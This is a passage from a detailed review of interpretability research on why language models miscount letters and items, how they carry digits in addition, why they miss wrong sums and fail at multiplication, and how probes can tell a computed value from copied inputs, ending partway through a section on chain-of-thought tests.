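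When the repaired model could generate any token, it scored 0% on counting objects, down from 7.2% before the repair. The digits were competing with about 152,000 other tokens, most of which have longer rows, and longer rows tend to produce larger logits. When Garcia allowed only digits during generation, the repaired model scored 59.2%.

A change earlier in the model worked much better. Garcia applied LoRA to the attention weights that help determine which tokens a head attends to and what it copies from them. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices to add to them, which here had 7.67 million parameters in total. After training on a mixture of object counting, letter counting and addition, the model averaged 83.1% accuracy in free generation across five training runs, which ranged from 71.5% to 89.0%.

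The retrained rows are weaker evidence for Garcia's explanation than they seem. Training nine rows to choose among nine digits is the same as training a linear probe on the final vector. Its success confirms that the count can be read from that vector, but not that the direction of the original rows caused the failure.

Two of Garcia's own results suggest that the angle predicts poorly whether a model can count. On counting questions in more natural prose, Qwen3 8B chose the right digit 88.7% of the time, although the cosine was just as low, at 0.015. In a separate test, retraining the digit rows on counting data raised accuracy from about 25% to 51.5%, but the cosine rose only to 0.028, which Garcia still treats as misaligned. One possible reason is that the choice between two digits depends on the difference between their rows, which can point along the count direction even if each row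 is almost perpendicular to it.

The success of the attention change doesn't show what the fault is either. In a comparison of places to apply LoRA, changing only the MLPs gave 96.0% in free generation, while changing the attention weights gave 63.5%. Yet by Garcia's logit-lens measure, the correct digit ranked 3,384th with the MLP change and 9th with the attention change. A model can evidently learn to count without the correct digit becoming more readable by this measure, even though the explanation predicts that it would.

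Sunnam, Magazine and colleagues reached the same diagnosis in six models in *The Unembedding Bottleneck* (2026). They trained a small correction to the unembedding, which raised accuracy on single-digit counts by up to 80%. This result also shows that a new readout can recover the count, but it doesn't explain why the original one fails.

### Large counts that lie close together

Models that count small numbers correctly often fail at larger ones. Knowing how a count builds up helps explain why. In *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2026) studied lists of repeated items and found that the vector at each item carries a running count, which they could extract and transfer to another context. The last item's vector holds most of the total. Small counts appear in the lower layers and larger ones only in higher layers.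 The models also use separators such as commas as a shortcut for counting.

If larger counts need more layers, the number of layers limits how high a model can count precisely in one pass. Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) draw this conclusion in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy* and propose splitting a long list into shorter ones that the model counts separately, so that each count stays within its range.

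In *Count Me If You Can* (2026), Bai and Mehrotra calculated the average vector for each count in two models with about 30 billion parameters. The averages for neighbouring large counts were three to six times closer together than those for neighbouring small counts, which makes errors more likely. Suppose the averages for 3 and 4 are 6 units apart, those for 93 and 94 are 1.5 units apart, and individual vectors scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 1 unit. A readout that picks the nearer average would confuse 3 with 4 about 0.1% of the time and 93 with 94 about 23% of the time.

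Bai and Mehrotra found that representations of large counts, besides being more compressed than those of small counts, spread over more dimensions and become unstable near the output. *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* (2026) reports that in the last layer of a Qwen3 model, the average representations for counts of 1 to 10 lie almost on a straight line, with an effective dimension of 1.3, while those for 91 to 100 have an effective dimension of 6.8. A readout that works for small counts may therefore not work for large ones.

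*When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024), an older theoretical paper, describes a different kind of crowding. Small transformers became much worse at counting once the number of different tokens exceeded the number of dimensions in their vectors. That limit depends on how many kinds of token share the space rather than how many tokens there are to count.

Bai and Mehrotra could recover the count with a linear readout even when the model's answer was wrong, so crowding does not erase the information. They found that suppressing late MLPs improved accuracy on high counts by up to 20% without reducing it on low ones. Datta and colleagues also found that late MLPs reduce accuracy, but in Bai and Mehrotra's results this happens only on high counts.

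### How far leading models can count

Dai and Fan, in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (2026), measured how far 126 model variants could count a sequence such as "a, a, a" without tools. They call this limit Stable Counting Capacity. At each length, they tested 16 sequences that could be up to 20% shorter or longer than that length, and they increased the length while the average error stayed below 5% of it. Every model's limit was far below the amount of text it can accept. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), a later version of the study, reports that the limits of different models span two orders of magnitude. The limit also depends on formatting. One frontier model could count to 89 when commas separated the letters, but only to 19 when section signs did. The first version dates from May 2026, so newer models may count further.

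The models fail abruptly. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, counted exactly over a long range and then jumped to round numbers such as 500 or 1,000, often far from the true count. If crowding, the overlap between neighbouring counts, were the only cause, the answers should be off by one or two at first and then drift further.

Dai and Fan found little benefit from letting models reason before they answer. Reasoning variants often used several times as many tokens but had about the same limit. The benefit is much clearer with short inputs. *LLM The Genius Paradox* (2025) found reasoning to be the most reliable way to improve counting within words, ahead of fine-tuning and worked examples. When Ait Hou and colleagues made three of their models enumerate the items before giving the total, accuracy rose to between 97 and 100% on lists of 10 to 15 items. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) describes the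 hypothesis that thinking builds a count that direct answers lack. The probe results are hard to reconcile with the strong form of that hypothesis, but writing the items out does give the model a second, more usable record of the count. A model gains no such record if it reasons about a long run of identical letters without listing them.

Dai and Fan also looked inside Gemma 3 27B, which made its first error at 27 items. Up to that point, a single direction in its vectors tracked the count almost perfectly. After that, both the tracking and the answers broke down. Dai and Fan conclude that the model has a limited number of internal states for counting, like a person counting on their fingers, and loses the count when it runs out of them.

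This contradicts Bai and Mehrotra, who could still recover the count from failed runs, but the difference may come from the methods. Dai and Fan fitted their direction to successful counts and then applied it to longer sequences. Ait Hou and colleagues found that a probe trained on lists of 3 to 10 items predicted about 10 for every longer list, but a probe also trained on most of the longer lengths could predict lengths it had not seen. Gemma may likewise have continued to represent the count along a direction that Dai and Fan did not measure. Dai and Fan also tried to correct failed counts by moving the vector along their direction to where it should have been. This did not reliably help in 40 trials, which suggests that the model's answer depends on more than that one direction.

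### Experiments that could decide between the explanations

Crowding can't explain why Datta and colleagues' models failed on counts of 1 to 3, because small counts lie well apart. Late suppression and misalignment could both apply to small counts, but they predict different results in the middle layers. If late layers suppress a correct answer, the logit lens should show that answer ranked first at an earlier layer. If the count is misaligned with the unembedding, the logit lens should rank the wrong digits higher at every layer.

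Garcia's measurements fit misalignment better, at least for counting objects in Qwen3 8B. At the last prompt position, the right number ranked first among the numbers 1 to 20 in 41.6% of prompts at layer 26, the highest share at any layer, and in 38.6% at the last layer. The late layers therefore lowered this share by only three points, and for most prompts there was no readable correct answer to suppress.

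A decisive experiment would test one model on one set of prompts, with both small and large counts, and remove the late components on the prompts that the model gets wrong. If late suppression causes the errors, the right answer should return. If misalignment causes them, the removal should at best replace one wrong answer with another, and only a new readout should help. If crowding causes them, errors should be rare for small counts and fall mostly on neighbouring numbers. Retraining the readout alone would not distinguish suppression from misalignment, because the count is still present at the end under both explanations.

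Venkatesh ran a similar test with lists that repeat one word. When asked to count ten repetitions of "apple", Llama 3.2 1B answered 8 and Llama 3.2 3B answered 14. In the 1B model, the MLP in layer 14 of 16 changed the leading number from 12 to 8. Before this MLP, 12 led for every list tested from 8 to 15 words, which is evidence against Venkatesh's description of the MLP as overwriting a correct count. Setting the MLP's output to zero changed the answer for lists of 12 and 15 words from 8 to 16 but corrected no wrong answers, as we would expect from misalignment.

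In the 3B model, 10 was the top prediction for lists of 10, 11 and 12 words until the MLP in layer 26 changed it to 14. When Venkatesh replaced that MLP's output with its average output on lists of different words, the model answered 11, 11 and 13. The second answer is right and the others are off by one, so here a late component does seem to override a roughly correct count. Both results are tentative because the analysis used only one prompt per condition.

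There may be no single explanation for all models. On identical prompts, Ait Hou and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 32B always counted ten common words correctly but counted eleven correctly only 5% of the time, usually answering 12. Gemma 2 27B also tended to replace odd numbers with even ones, whereas Llama 3.1 70B almost always counted too low when it was wrong. They then reversed the output of a late MLP and halved its size. This corrected 20% of the failures on odd lengths in Qwen 2.5 32B and 25% in the 14B version, but only 5.5% in Gemma, so two models can make the same mistake for different reasons. Even in Qwen, the change fixed 84 answers but spoiled 182.

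### Counting characters to break a line

Language models can count well when their training has prepared them for it. Much of their training text has a fixed line width, so a model has to track the number of characters in the current line to predict where it will end. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) explained how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, does this. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability.

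The mechanism has three steps:

1. The model adds up the lengths of the tokens to get the number of characters in the current line, and works out the line width from the earlier lines.
2. Attention heads compare the two numbers to estimate how many characters are left.
3. The model compares this estimate with the length of the word it is about to write, and starts a new line if the word doesn't fit.

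As the count rises from 1 to 150, the average vector inside the model moves along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of the variation. The curve is a compromise between a straight line, which would put neighbouring counts too close together to tell apart, and a separate dimension for each count, which would need too many dimensions. To compare the current count with the line width, an attention head rotates the curve for one so that it lines up with the curve for the other at a fixed offset. The head's score is then high when, for example, the line has only a few characters left. Several heads with different offsets together give a more precise estimate.

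Gurnee and colleagues confirmed that the model uses this curve. When they removed the curve's dimensions from an early layer, the model's predictions became much worse where a new line was due and hardly changed elsewhere. In a line of 42 characters, they also replaced the part of the vector that holds the count with the average for other counts, which changed whether the model started a new line.

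The line-breaking mechanism has properties that the letter-counting studies treat as faults. It too represents large counts less distinctly. The features that Gurnee and colleagues found each respond to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 characters, and the ranges get wider as the counts rise. Probes for the exact count were typically off by about five characters. The model also keeps the number of characters left and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular directions. This helps the model because a simple boundary can then separate the words that fit from those that don't. Perpendicular directions are a problem only if the next step has not learned to read them.

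The line-breaking task also doesn't require the model to write its count as a digit. The model only has to decide whether to write a line break, and its training text contains many examples of that decision but far fewer sentences that state how many i's are in "distribution". Model size seems to matter less than one might expect. *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* reproduced the work in open models and found that several modern model families predict line breaks reliably, while even the largest version of GPT-2 is weak at it.

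## Adding numbers from left to right

On paper, people add from the right. For 147 + 258, they start with the units, where 7 + 8 = 15, so they write 5 and carry 1. The tens give 4 + 5 + 1 = 10, so they write 0 and carry 1 again. The hundreds give 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, so the sum is 405. A language model has to write the 4 first. That 4 depends on the units, because the tens digits add up to 9 and a carry from the units brings them to 10. If the second number were 252, the units would produce no carry and the answer would be 399.

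When the model starts to answer, every digit is already in its input, but it has to compute the carry that starts in the units and passes through the tens in one forward pass. How much of the answer it must compute in that pass depends on how it splits numbers into tokens. Mistral 7B and the Gemma 2 models write one digit per token. Llama 3 has a token for every number up to 999, so it has to produce all three digits of 405 in a single step.

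### Numbers stored digit by digit

The errors that models make when adding suggest that they don't represent a number such as 147 as a single quantity, like a point on a line. Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, had Llama 3 8B add seven numbers and found that most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. Noise in a single quantity would more often put the answer off by one or two.

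They then trained probes that place each digit t on a circle, at the point (cos 2πt/10, sin 2πt/10), so that 9 lies next to 0. On numbers left out of the training data, these probes recovered all the digits 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. A circular probe for the whole number succeeded at most about 1% of the time. To test whether the model uses the digit circles, they moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should turn 375 into 325, and asked the model to add 0. The model gave the exact intended number 10 to 15% of the time and came close about half the time. An edit aimed at the whole value worked less than 1% of the time. The model therefore uses the digit representation, though probably alongside others.

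Llama 3 8B also seems to compute each column separately. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) looked for MLP neurons that respond to the digits of one column. They gave the model 347 + 231 (578) but replaced the activations of its units neurons with those from 261 + 512 (773). If those neurons handle only the units, the model should answer 573. Across 200 such pairs, the model switched to the intended answer 51% of the time when they replaced the units neurons, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds.

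When the copied units required a carry, as in 347 + 415, the model mostly answered 572 instead of 582. The units neurons changed the units digit but did not pass on the carry, so the carry must reach the tens digit by another route.

### Looking one digit ahead

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, proposed that models estimate a carry from the next column alone. Suppose a model adds k numbers, and the digits in the next column to the right add up to t. That column can itself receive a carry of anything from 0 to k − 1, so the carry it passes on lies between

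⌊t/10⌋ and ⌊(t + k − 1)/10⌋,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. If the two values agree, the next column settles the matter. If they differ, the hypothesis is that the model picks one of them at random. In 147 + 293, t is 13 and both values are 1. In 147 + 258, t is 9 and the values are 0 and 1, so the model should write 3 as often as 4.

For up to ten numbers, the two values differ when the last digit of t is one of the k − 1 highest digits, which means 9 for two numbers and 7, 8 or 9 for four. If the digits are random, every last digit of t is equally likely, so the next column leaves the carry undecided in (k − 1)/10 of cases, or 10% for two numbers and 30% for four. A random choice is wrong half the time, so the model should get 95% of these digits right with two numbers and 85% with four. Baeumel and colleagues predict 97.4% and 87.8% because they treat all column sums as equally likely,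 although two digits can add up to 9 in ten ways and to 18 in only one.

On sums of two three-digit numbers, first-digit accuracy was 94.0% for Mistral 7B, 92.2% for Gemma 2 2B and 98.8% for Gemma 2 9B. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy is too high to fit the hypothesis, because a model that ignored the units digits could reach only about 96%, even if it always chose the more likely carry.

Baeumel and colleagues also tested 100 problems of each carry type. The table shows how often each model got the hundreds digit right.

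| Carry type | Example | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Carry from units stops at tens | 236 + 125 | 100% | 96% | 99% |
| Carry starts in tens | 252 + 163 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Tens add up to 9, units carry | 246 + 155 | 77% | 68% | 94% |
| Tens add up to 9, no carry | 256 + 142 | 71% | 75% | 80% |

The best evidence for the hypothesis is that the errors occur where it predicts, but the models make fewer errors than it predicts. A model that ignored the units could not distinguish the last two types. Any tendency that raised its accuracy on one would lower its accuracy equally on the other, so its accuracy on the two would average 50%. The actual averages are 74%, 72% and 87%. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that Gemma 2 9B tends to carry in uncertain cases, but it would then do badly on the last type, where it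 scored 80%. These models must be using some information from the units, even if unreliably.

Baeumel and colleagues also trained linear probes on the vectors from which Mistral and Gemma predict the hundreds digit. The probes were much better at predicting the answer's tens digit than its units digit, which they got right less than 24% of the time. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the models disregard the units when predicting the hundreds digit. However, this prediction requires only whether the units produce a carry, not the units digit itself. Knowing only whether there is a carry is enough to guess the units digit correctly 19% of the time, compared with about 10% without that information. The probes' low accuracy on the units digit therefore doesn't rule out that the models represent the carry.

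As the list of numbers grew, accuracy on the first digit fell roughly along the predicted curve, and below it for eight or more numbers. A short lookahead alone would not cause such a steep decline. When a model adds four numbers and the next column's sum ends in 9, any carry into that column raises the carry out of it by one, and with random digits a carry comes in 93% of the time. A model that looked one digit ahead and always chose the likelier carry would still get about 95% of the hundreds digits right. A model would also have to guess poorly between the possible carries to do as badly as the curve predicts.

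The same test requires longer numbers for Llama 3, because it writes three digits per token. In 111,382 + 111,634, a carry that starts in the tens passes through the hundreds into the thousands, the last digit of the first token. Llama 3 70B got the thousands digit right in 48% of such problems, compared with 67% when the carry started in the hundreds and 79% when there was no carry. Long carries lower this model's accuracy too, but it also got 21 to 30% of digits wrong in problems without any carry, which the hypothesis does not explain.

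### An intervention on the carry

Baeumel and colleagues looked for this lookahead inside Gemma 2 9B. While the model writes the hundreds digit, a group of neurons in layers 28 to 31 already responds to the tens column, but no comparable group responds to the units. They ran the model on 347 + 231 = 578, where nothing carries, and replaced the activations of the tens neurons with those from 347 + 482 = 829, where the tens carry. The probability of 5 as the first digit fell by 49.6 percentage points, and that of 6 rose by 48.8.

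The patch added one to the original first digit, as a carry would, rather than copying the 8 that starts the second problem's answer. This is good evidence that Gemma gets the carry from the next column through these neurons. It doesn't show that the model lacks information about carries from further away, because the tens column alone decides the carry in both problems. The patch also turns a right answer into a wrong one. A test of the failure itself would take a problem that the model gets wrong, like 147 + 258, supply the missing carry and see whether the answer becomes right.

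### Sums that almost reach a carry

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, offer an explanation that allows for partial information from the units. They propose that a model estimates how close the columns to the right come to producing a carry. If t₁ is the sum of the next column, t₂ the sum of the one after it, and so on, this quantity is

Φ = t₁/10 + t₂/100 + t₃/1000 + …

and the correct carry is Φ rounded down. For 147 + 258, Φ is 0.9 + 0.15 = 1.05, so the carry is 1. For 147 + 252 it is 0.99, so there is no carry. If the model's estimate of Φ contains random noise with standard deviation σ, the estimate will sometimes land on the wrong side of a whole number. The chance of an error is

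P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ),

where δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point and Q(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x.

Wen and colleagues tested this on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers in Qwen3 4B. Errors were most common when Φ was close to a whole number and least common when it was halfway between two whole numbers. The formula fitted the error rates well (R² = 0.80), with σ at about 0.05. With that much noise, a model would miss the carry in 147 + 258 about 16% of the time and add a false carry in 147 + 252 about 42% of the time. It would almost never make a carry error in 147 + 293, where Φ is 1.4.

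This would explain why accuracy is poor but better than chance when the tens add up to 9. If models estimate Φ, they should also make more errors when the units add up to 10 than when they add up to 18, because the first case is closer to the threshold. The error rates should be the same if models ignore the units.

Wen and colleagues then tried to correct the model's answers, using one probe to read the sum of the current column from the final layer and another to read Φ. They replaced the digit the model was about to write whenever the two probes implied a different one. This raised accuracy from 86.3% to 89.6%. In a variant of the test without any tolerance for noise, using the true carry with the probe for the column sum raised accuracy to 96.0%, while using the true column sum with the probe for Φ gave only 90.5%. The carry therefore seems to be the weaker part of the computation.

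They also shifted final-layer vectors from the average for one digit towards the average for the next, which changed the model's answer. This is weaker evidence, because such a shift at the final layer would favour the next digit however the model had computed the carry. They acknowledge they have not located the circuit that does the addition.

### Accepting a wrong sum

A model that adds correctly may still fail to notice someone else's mistake. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) gave four small models short solutions to word problems and asked whether the reasoning was valid. In one kind of wrong solution, the equation reads 5 + 8 = 16 but the last sentence gives the correct total, 13 apples. In another, both give 16. The researchers paired each wrong solution with a correct one and counted a pair only if the model judged both solutions correctly.

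| Model | Error in the equation only | Same error in both places |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 60.5% | 12.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B | 99.0% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 87.7% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3 Mini 3.8B | 89.5% | 41.0% |

All four models were always right when they had to complete the equations themselves. They could compute 5 + 8 = 13 but did not use this result to check the solution.

Bertolazzi and colleagues found attention heads that compare the two stated numbers. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, these "consistency heads" are in layers 12 and 13. Their attention between a digit in the equation's result and the corresponding digit in the final answer is high when the two match. If both numbers are 16, for example, the model accepts the solution. The researchers copied the attention patterns of six such heads from a prompt with an error only in the equation into a prompt with the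 same error in both the equation and the final answer. The model then detected far more of the errors. The researchers had to multiply the copied patterns by about three, so the experiment shows that an amplified mismatch signal can control the verdict, but not that a signal of normal strength would.

The model computes the sum itself mostly in higher layers, and in Qwen 2.5 1.5B a linear probe could read the correct result only there. Since information cannot move back to lower layers within a forward pass, a comparison in layer 12 cannot use a result from layer 22.

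To get around this, Bertolazzi and colleagues took the vector from layer 22 at the first digit of the equation's result and added it to layer 1 at the second digit. All the sums in their test lie between 10 and 19, so at the 1 in "5 + 8 = 16" the model is predicting the second digit, and its upper layers favour 3. The intervention makes this information available at the wrong digit, 6, early enough for the model to compare it with the 6. It raised Qwen 2.5 1.5B's accuracy on repeated errors by about 81 percentage points. The model also had to accept the correct solutions, so it can't have achieved this by rejecting everything. The improvement was also large in Qwen 2.5 Math and Phi-3 Mini but modest in Llama 3.2 3B.

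This resembles the back-patching experiments on two-hop questions and supports the idea that the model computes the right result too late. But the intervention may not make the model check the arithmetic. Adding a trace of 3 to the position of the 6 could just make the equation's result look different from the final answer, which the consistency heads would detect. Timing also can't be the whole explanation, because having the right result early doesn't help a model that hasn't learned to compare it with the stated one. In Qwen 2.5 Math, the probe could read the correct sum with moderate accuracy in the middle layers, yet this model caught the fewest repeated errors.

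Larger models may check more reliably. *The Readout Shortcut* (2026) reports that models with 1 to 3 billion parameters tend to finish a written calculation by copying whichever number stands just before the answer. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters assigned a probability of at most 30% to a wrong number planted there.

### A training fix for multiplication

Each column in an addition problem depends on the others only through the carry. Multiplication is harder because each digit of the result also combines several pairs of input digits. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers. They wrote all numbers with the units first, so each carry could be worked out before the digit that needed it, and any remaining difficulty had another cause.

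Number the digits of the two factors a₀, a₁, … and b₀, b₁, … from the units up. The products that belong to position k add up to

sₖ = Σ aᵢbⱼ, over all pairs with i + j = k.

Adding the carry rₖ₋₁ from the previous position gives a running sum, ĉₖ = sₖ + rₖ₋₁. Its last digit is the answer's digit at position k, and the remaining digits form the next carry, rₖ. In 12 × 34, position 0 gives 2 × 4 = 8. Position 1 gives 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so the model should write 0 and carry 1. Position 2 gives 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, and the answer is 408. With four-digit factors, the middle positions need up to four products each, plus a carry that depends on all the earlier positions.

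A two-layer transformer trained directly on questions and answers got about 81% of the digits right but fewer than 1% of the complete answers. It learned the first three digits and the last, but never the four in between. A twelve-layer model failed in the same way. Bai and colleagues then used implicit chain of thought, a method that starts with training examples that include the written steps of the calculation and gradually removes those steps until only the question and answer remain. With this training, the same two-layer architecture got every test problem right without writing any steps.

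They compared the two models to find out what the second had learned. In the second model's first layer, each attention head reads a pair of digits and stores information about their product at an earlier position in the text. When the model writes an answer digit, heads in the second layer collect the products that digit depends on. For the third digit, these include a₂b₀, a₁b₁ and a₀b₂. Linear probes could predict the running sum ĉₖ much more accurately in the second model than in the one that failed.

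This suggested a fix. Bai and colleagues trained a new model without any written steps, but added a second objective: a linear readout from two attention heads in the second layer had to predict ĉₖ at every answer digit. The total loss was

L = L_LM + λ · L_aux,

where L_LM is the usual loss for predicting the next token, L_aux is the average squared error in the running sum, and λ sets its weight. The new model got 99% of the problems right, and its heads collected the products in a similar way.

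Here the explanation led to a change in training that removed the failure, which is stronger evidence than a probe alone. But the extra objective gives the model the value of a useful intermediate step, so it replaces one form of guidance with another. The result also does not mean that transformers cannot learn multiplication from answers alone, since Bai and colleagues cite a fine-tuned model with 2 billion parameters that reached 95% accuracy.

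Two later studies changed the format instead. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that the distant connections come from writing numbers in a single line. With the products in a two-dimensional grid, each step needs only neighbouring cells, and a model with 321 parameters is enough. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) keeps the single line but puts a space before each digit of the answer. A small transformer trained on this format represents the incoming carry at the space, just before it writes the digit. Both results suggest that the models in Bai and colleagues' study failed partly because the usual format makes a good procedure hard to learn.

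### Arithmetic without a chain of thought in 2026

With a chain of thought, a model can write out the columns from right to left and compute each carry before using it. High scores on arithmetic are therefore weak evidence of what a model can do in one pass. In *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test updated in June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got all 35 multiplications right, including products of two nine-digit numbers. These scores measure arithmetic without a chain of thought only if the models did no hidden reasoning.

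Broader tests that do prevent written reasoning show slower progress. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how long a person needs for tasks that a model can complete in half of its attempts without a chain of thought. The corresponding measure for software tasks with reasoning doubles every 182 days, and the measure without reasoning has been doubling about half as fast. Redwood Research attributes most of the gains since GPT-4 to written reasoning rather than to more reasoning in a single pass.

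*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) erased the chain of thought of open reasoning models and made them answer immediately. They still solved 13 to 33% of MATH-500, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, and the largest model solved the most. The share of problems that the models solved only with the chain of thought stayed at 52 to 60% across model sizes.

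## Whether the answer is worked out while reading or while writing

Consider the problem "a = 1 + b, b = 2 + 3; a?". To reach the answer, 6, a model needs the sub-answer b = 5. It might add 2 and 3 as soon as it reads b's equation and keep the result for later, or add them only when it writes out its reasoning. Its answers could look the same in both cases, but its errors would have different causes. A model that adds early can lose the 5 before it needs it, while one that adds late has to find the 2 and the 3 again and, if it must answer immediately, has few layers left for the rest of the problem.

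### The case for computing while writing

In *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) tested when models compute such values. They trained linear probes to predict a and b from the vectors at each token and layer, and counted a value as computed only once accuracy reached 90%. Before the model began its chain of thought, probe accuracy was 50.5% for b and 17.9% for a. Within the chain, it rose to between 95 and 100%. Using activation patching, they also found that changing the vectors for the problem itself hardly affected what the model wrote in its chain.

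*LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, the 2026 version of the paper, concludes that models compute sub-answers while they write. If this is right, the model does the calculation in the chain of thought rather than just writing down a result it already had.

The 90% rule is a weak point, though. When Kudo and colleagues also tested direct answers, without a chain, accuracy was 77.8%, but just before the answer the probe predicted b only 69.1% of the time. By the rule, the model had not computed b, although it usually either used b or reached the answer without it.

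### Why a probe can miss a digit that is there

In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Shalev Merin (2026) checked what such probes can show, starting with a digit copied from the question, which needs no computation. The tests used two ordinary transformers, Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B, and two looped ones, Ouro 1.4B and 2.6B, which run their layers up to four times. The models read grade-school math word problems from GSM8K. At the last prompt position, a standard probe, which sees one prompt at a time, identified the digit only 12 to 27% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

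The digit was there all the same. To show this, Shalev Merin made families of ten prompts that were identical except for the last digit of one number, so that any two prompts in a family form a minimal pair. Any difference between their vectors at a later position must come from that digit. If c is what the ten prompts have in common and e(d) is the effect of digit d, the vector is roughly

h = c + e(d).

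Subtracting the family's average removes c and leaves e(d) minus the average effect of the ten digits. A probe trained on these differences identified the digit in types of question it had not seen in training. It was right 79 to 88% of the time on average in three of the models and 92 to 97% of the time in Ouro 1.4B, so the digit has a similar effect whatever the question is about.

The standard probe fails because this trace is small. In Ouro 1.4B, the spread among the ten versions of a question was only 5 to 7% of the spread between questions. More training data helped, but even with about 45,000 training questions, the best standard probe on Qwen2.5 7B reached 52%, compared with 86% for minimal pairs. The minimal-pair probe can show that a digit is present, but it can't read the digit from a single new prompt, because it needs the other versions of the question to compute the average.

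This objection applies less strongly to Kudo and colleagues than it first seems, because their problems share one format and differ mainly in their numbers, so c varies little. On bare additions such as "What is 247 plus 580?", a standard probe read the last digits of both numbers 96 to 100% of the time. But when Shalev Merin repeated their probe on Qwen2.5 7B, its accuracy at the end of the question was only 59% for the first number in b's equation. Minimal pairs identified that number there every time, so the 90% rule would have missed a number that the model had certainly copied to that position.

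### Why a probe can find a result the model never computed

Shalev Merin also added an irrelevant sentence about benches in a park to the prompt, and the minimal-pair probe could later identify the number of benches 96 to 100% of the time and their colour 99 to 100%. A position near the end of a prompt therefore seems to hold copies of much that came before it, whether or not the task requires them.

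A probe can combine such copies itself. Suppose a vector holds the numbers x = 2 and y = 3 side by side, and the model has never added them. A linear probe can give each possible sum s the score

2s(x + y) − s²,

which for s = 4, 5 and 6 comes to 24, 25 and 24. The probe picks 5, and it would be right for any other x and y, because this score is always highest when s equals x + y. Its success would tell us that both numbers are present, but the addition would be the probe's.

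### Testing for a computed value

Shalev Merin proposed a series of tests to separate a computed value from copies of the inputs. The main ones are:

1. Compare the model's vectors with bare copies. The same probe gets only the input digits, each coded separately. If it does better on the model's vectors, the model has combined the digits in some way.
2. Swap the operation. In problems that need a sum, the vectors should reflect the sum more than the difference. In otherwise identical problems that need a difference, it should be the other way round.
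3. Replace the value. The researcher exchanges only the part of the vector that encodes the value for the same part from another problem, and checks whether the output changes accordingly. Shalev Merin calls this a clamp. The clamp leaves out the directions that encode the copied digits, because otherwise it could change the output by changing an input.

The second test is needed because a network can mix two digits in ways that make many combinations readable at once. After removing the copies from the vectors, Shalev Merin measured how much of the remaining variance the sum and the difference each explain. D₊ is the sum's lead over the difference in plus problems, and D₋ is the difference's lead over the sum in minus problems. The test statistic is

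I = (D₊ + D₋)/2.

If a model encodes differences more strongly in every problem, D₊ falls by as much as D₋ rises, so I stays the same. Mixing alone can still push I above zero. To measure this effect, Shalev Merin generated 420 synthetic data sets that contained copies and mixtures of the digits but no computed result. In these sets, the value of I was at most 0.19 of the variance that the needed value explained, so the test requires 0.30.

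To check that the tests could detect anything, Shalev Merin tried them on cases where the right result was known. Clamping one token before Qwen2.5 7B wrote b made it write the other problem's b in 61% of pairs, while replacing a random part of the vector never did. When the model had already written b and needed it four tokens later to compute a, the clamp changed a in 81% of pairs.

The first version of the operation swap compared probe accuracies. It failed to recognise b just before the model wrote it, because at that point a probe could read even random functions of the two digits at least 99% of the time, so the right operation didn't stand out. The version based on variance passed new tests in Qwen and Mistral 7B. In small transformers trained for the purpose, however, it also detected the value at positions where the model didn't use it. A positive result therefore shows at most that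 a value is present, and the clamp is needed to show that the model uses it.

### The re-test with a chain of thought

Shalev Merin applied these tests to Kudo and colleagues' problems in Qwen2.5 7B. Before the chain, the original type of probe now predicted b 64% of the time. The model had combined the digits, not just copied them, but the operation swap gave no clear result. That unclear result isn't evidence that b was absent, because the swap was just as unclear three tokens before b in the tests where the model was certainly about to write it.

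The chain doesn't seem to depend on an early result. In Kudo and colleagues' format, the model copies b's equation before solving it. From layer 12 onward, Shalev Merin replaced the whole vector at the end of b's equation, or at the end of the question, with the vector from another problem. In a small check of 40 pairs, this never changed the b that the model wrote, probably because the model computed b from the equation it had just written.

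In a shorter format, "b = 5, a = 6", the model has no copied equation to work from. Replacing the vector at the end of b's original equation changed the written b in 96% of pairs, but this effect seems to come from the copied digit rather than from a finished addition. Replacing only the part that encodes the copied digit also changed b in 96% of pairs, while replacing the part that encodes b beyond the copy changed it in 2%. A less careful clamp, which kept the copy, would have changed b in 30% of pairs and suggested that the model had already done the addition there.

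### The re-test without a chain of thought

A stricter test is possible when the model answers directly, because it can't write b down and read it back. For this test, Shalev Merin replaced whole vectors, which doesn't require knowing how the model encodes b.

The pairs of problems in this test have the same answer but a different b. For example:

- "a = 1 + b, b = 3 + 2" gives b = 5 and a = 6.
- "a = 2 + b, b = 3 + 1" gives b = 4 and a = 6.

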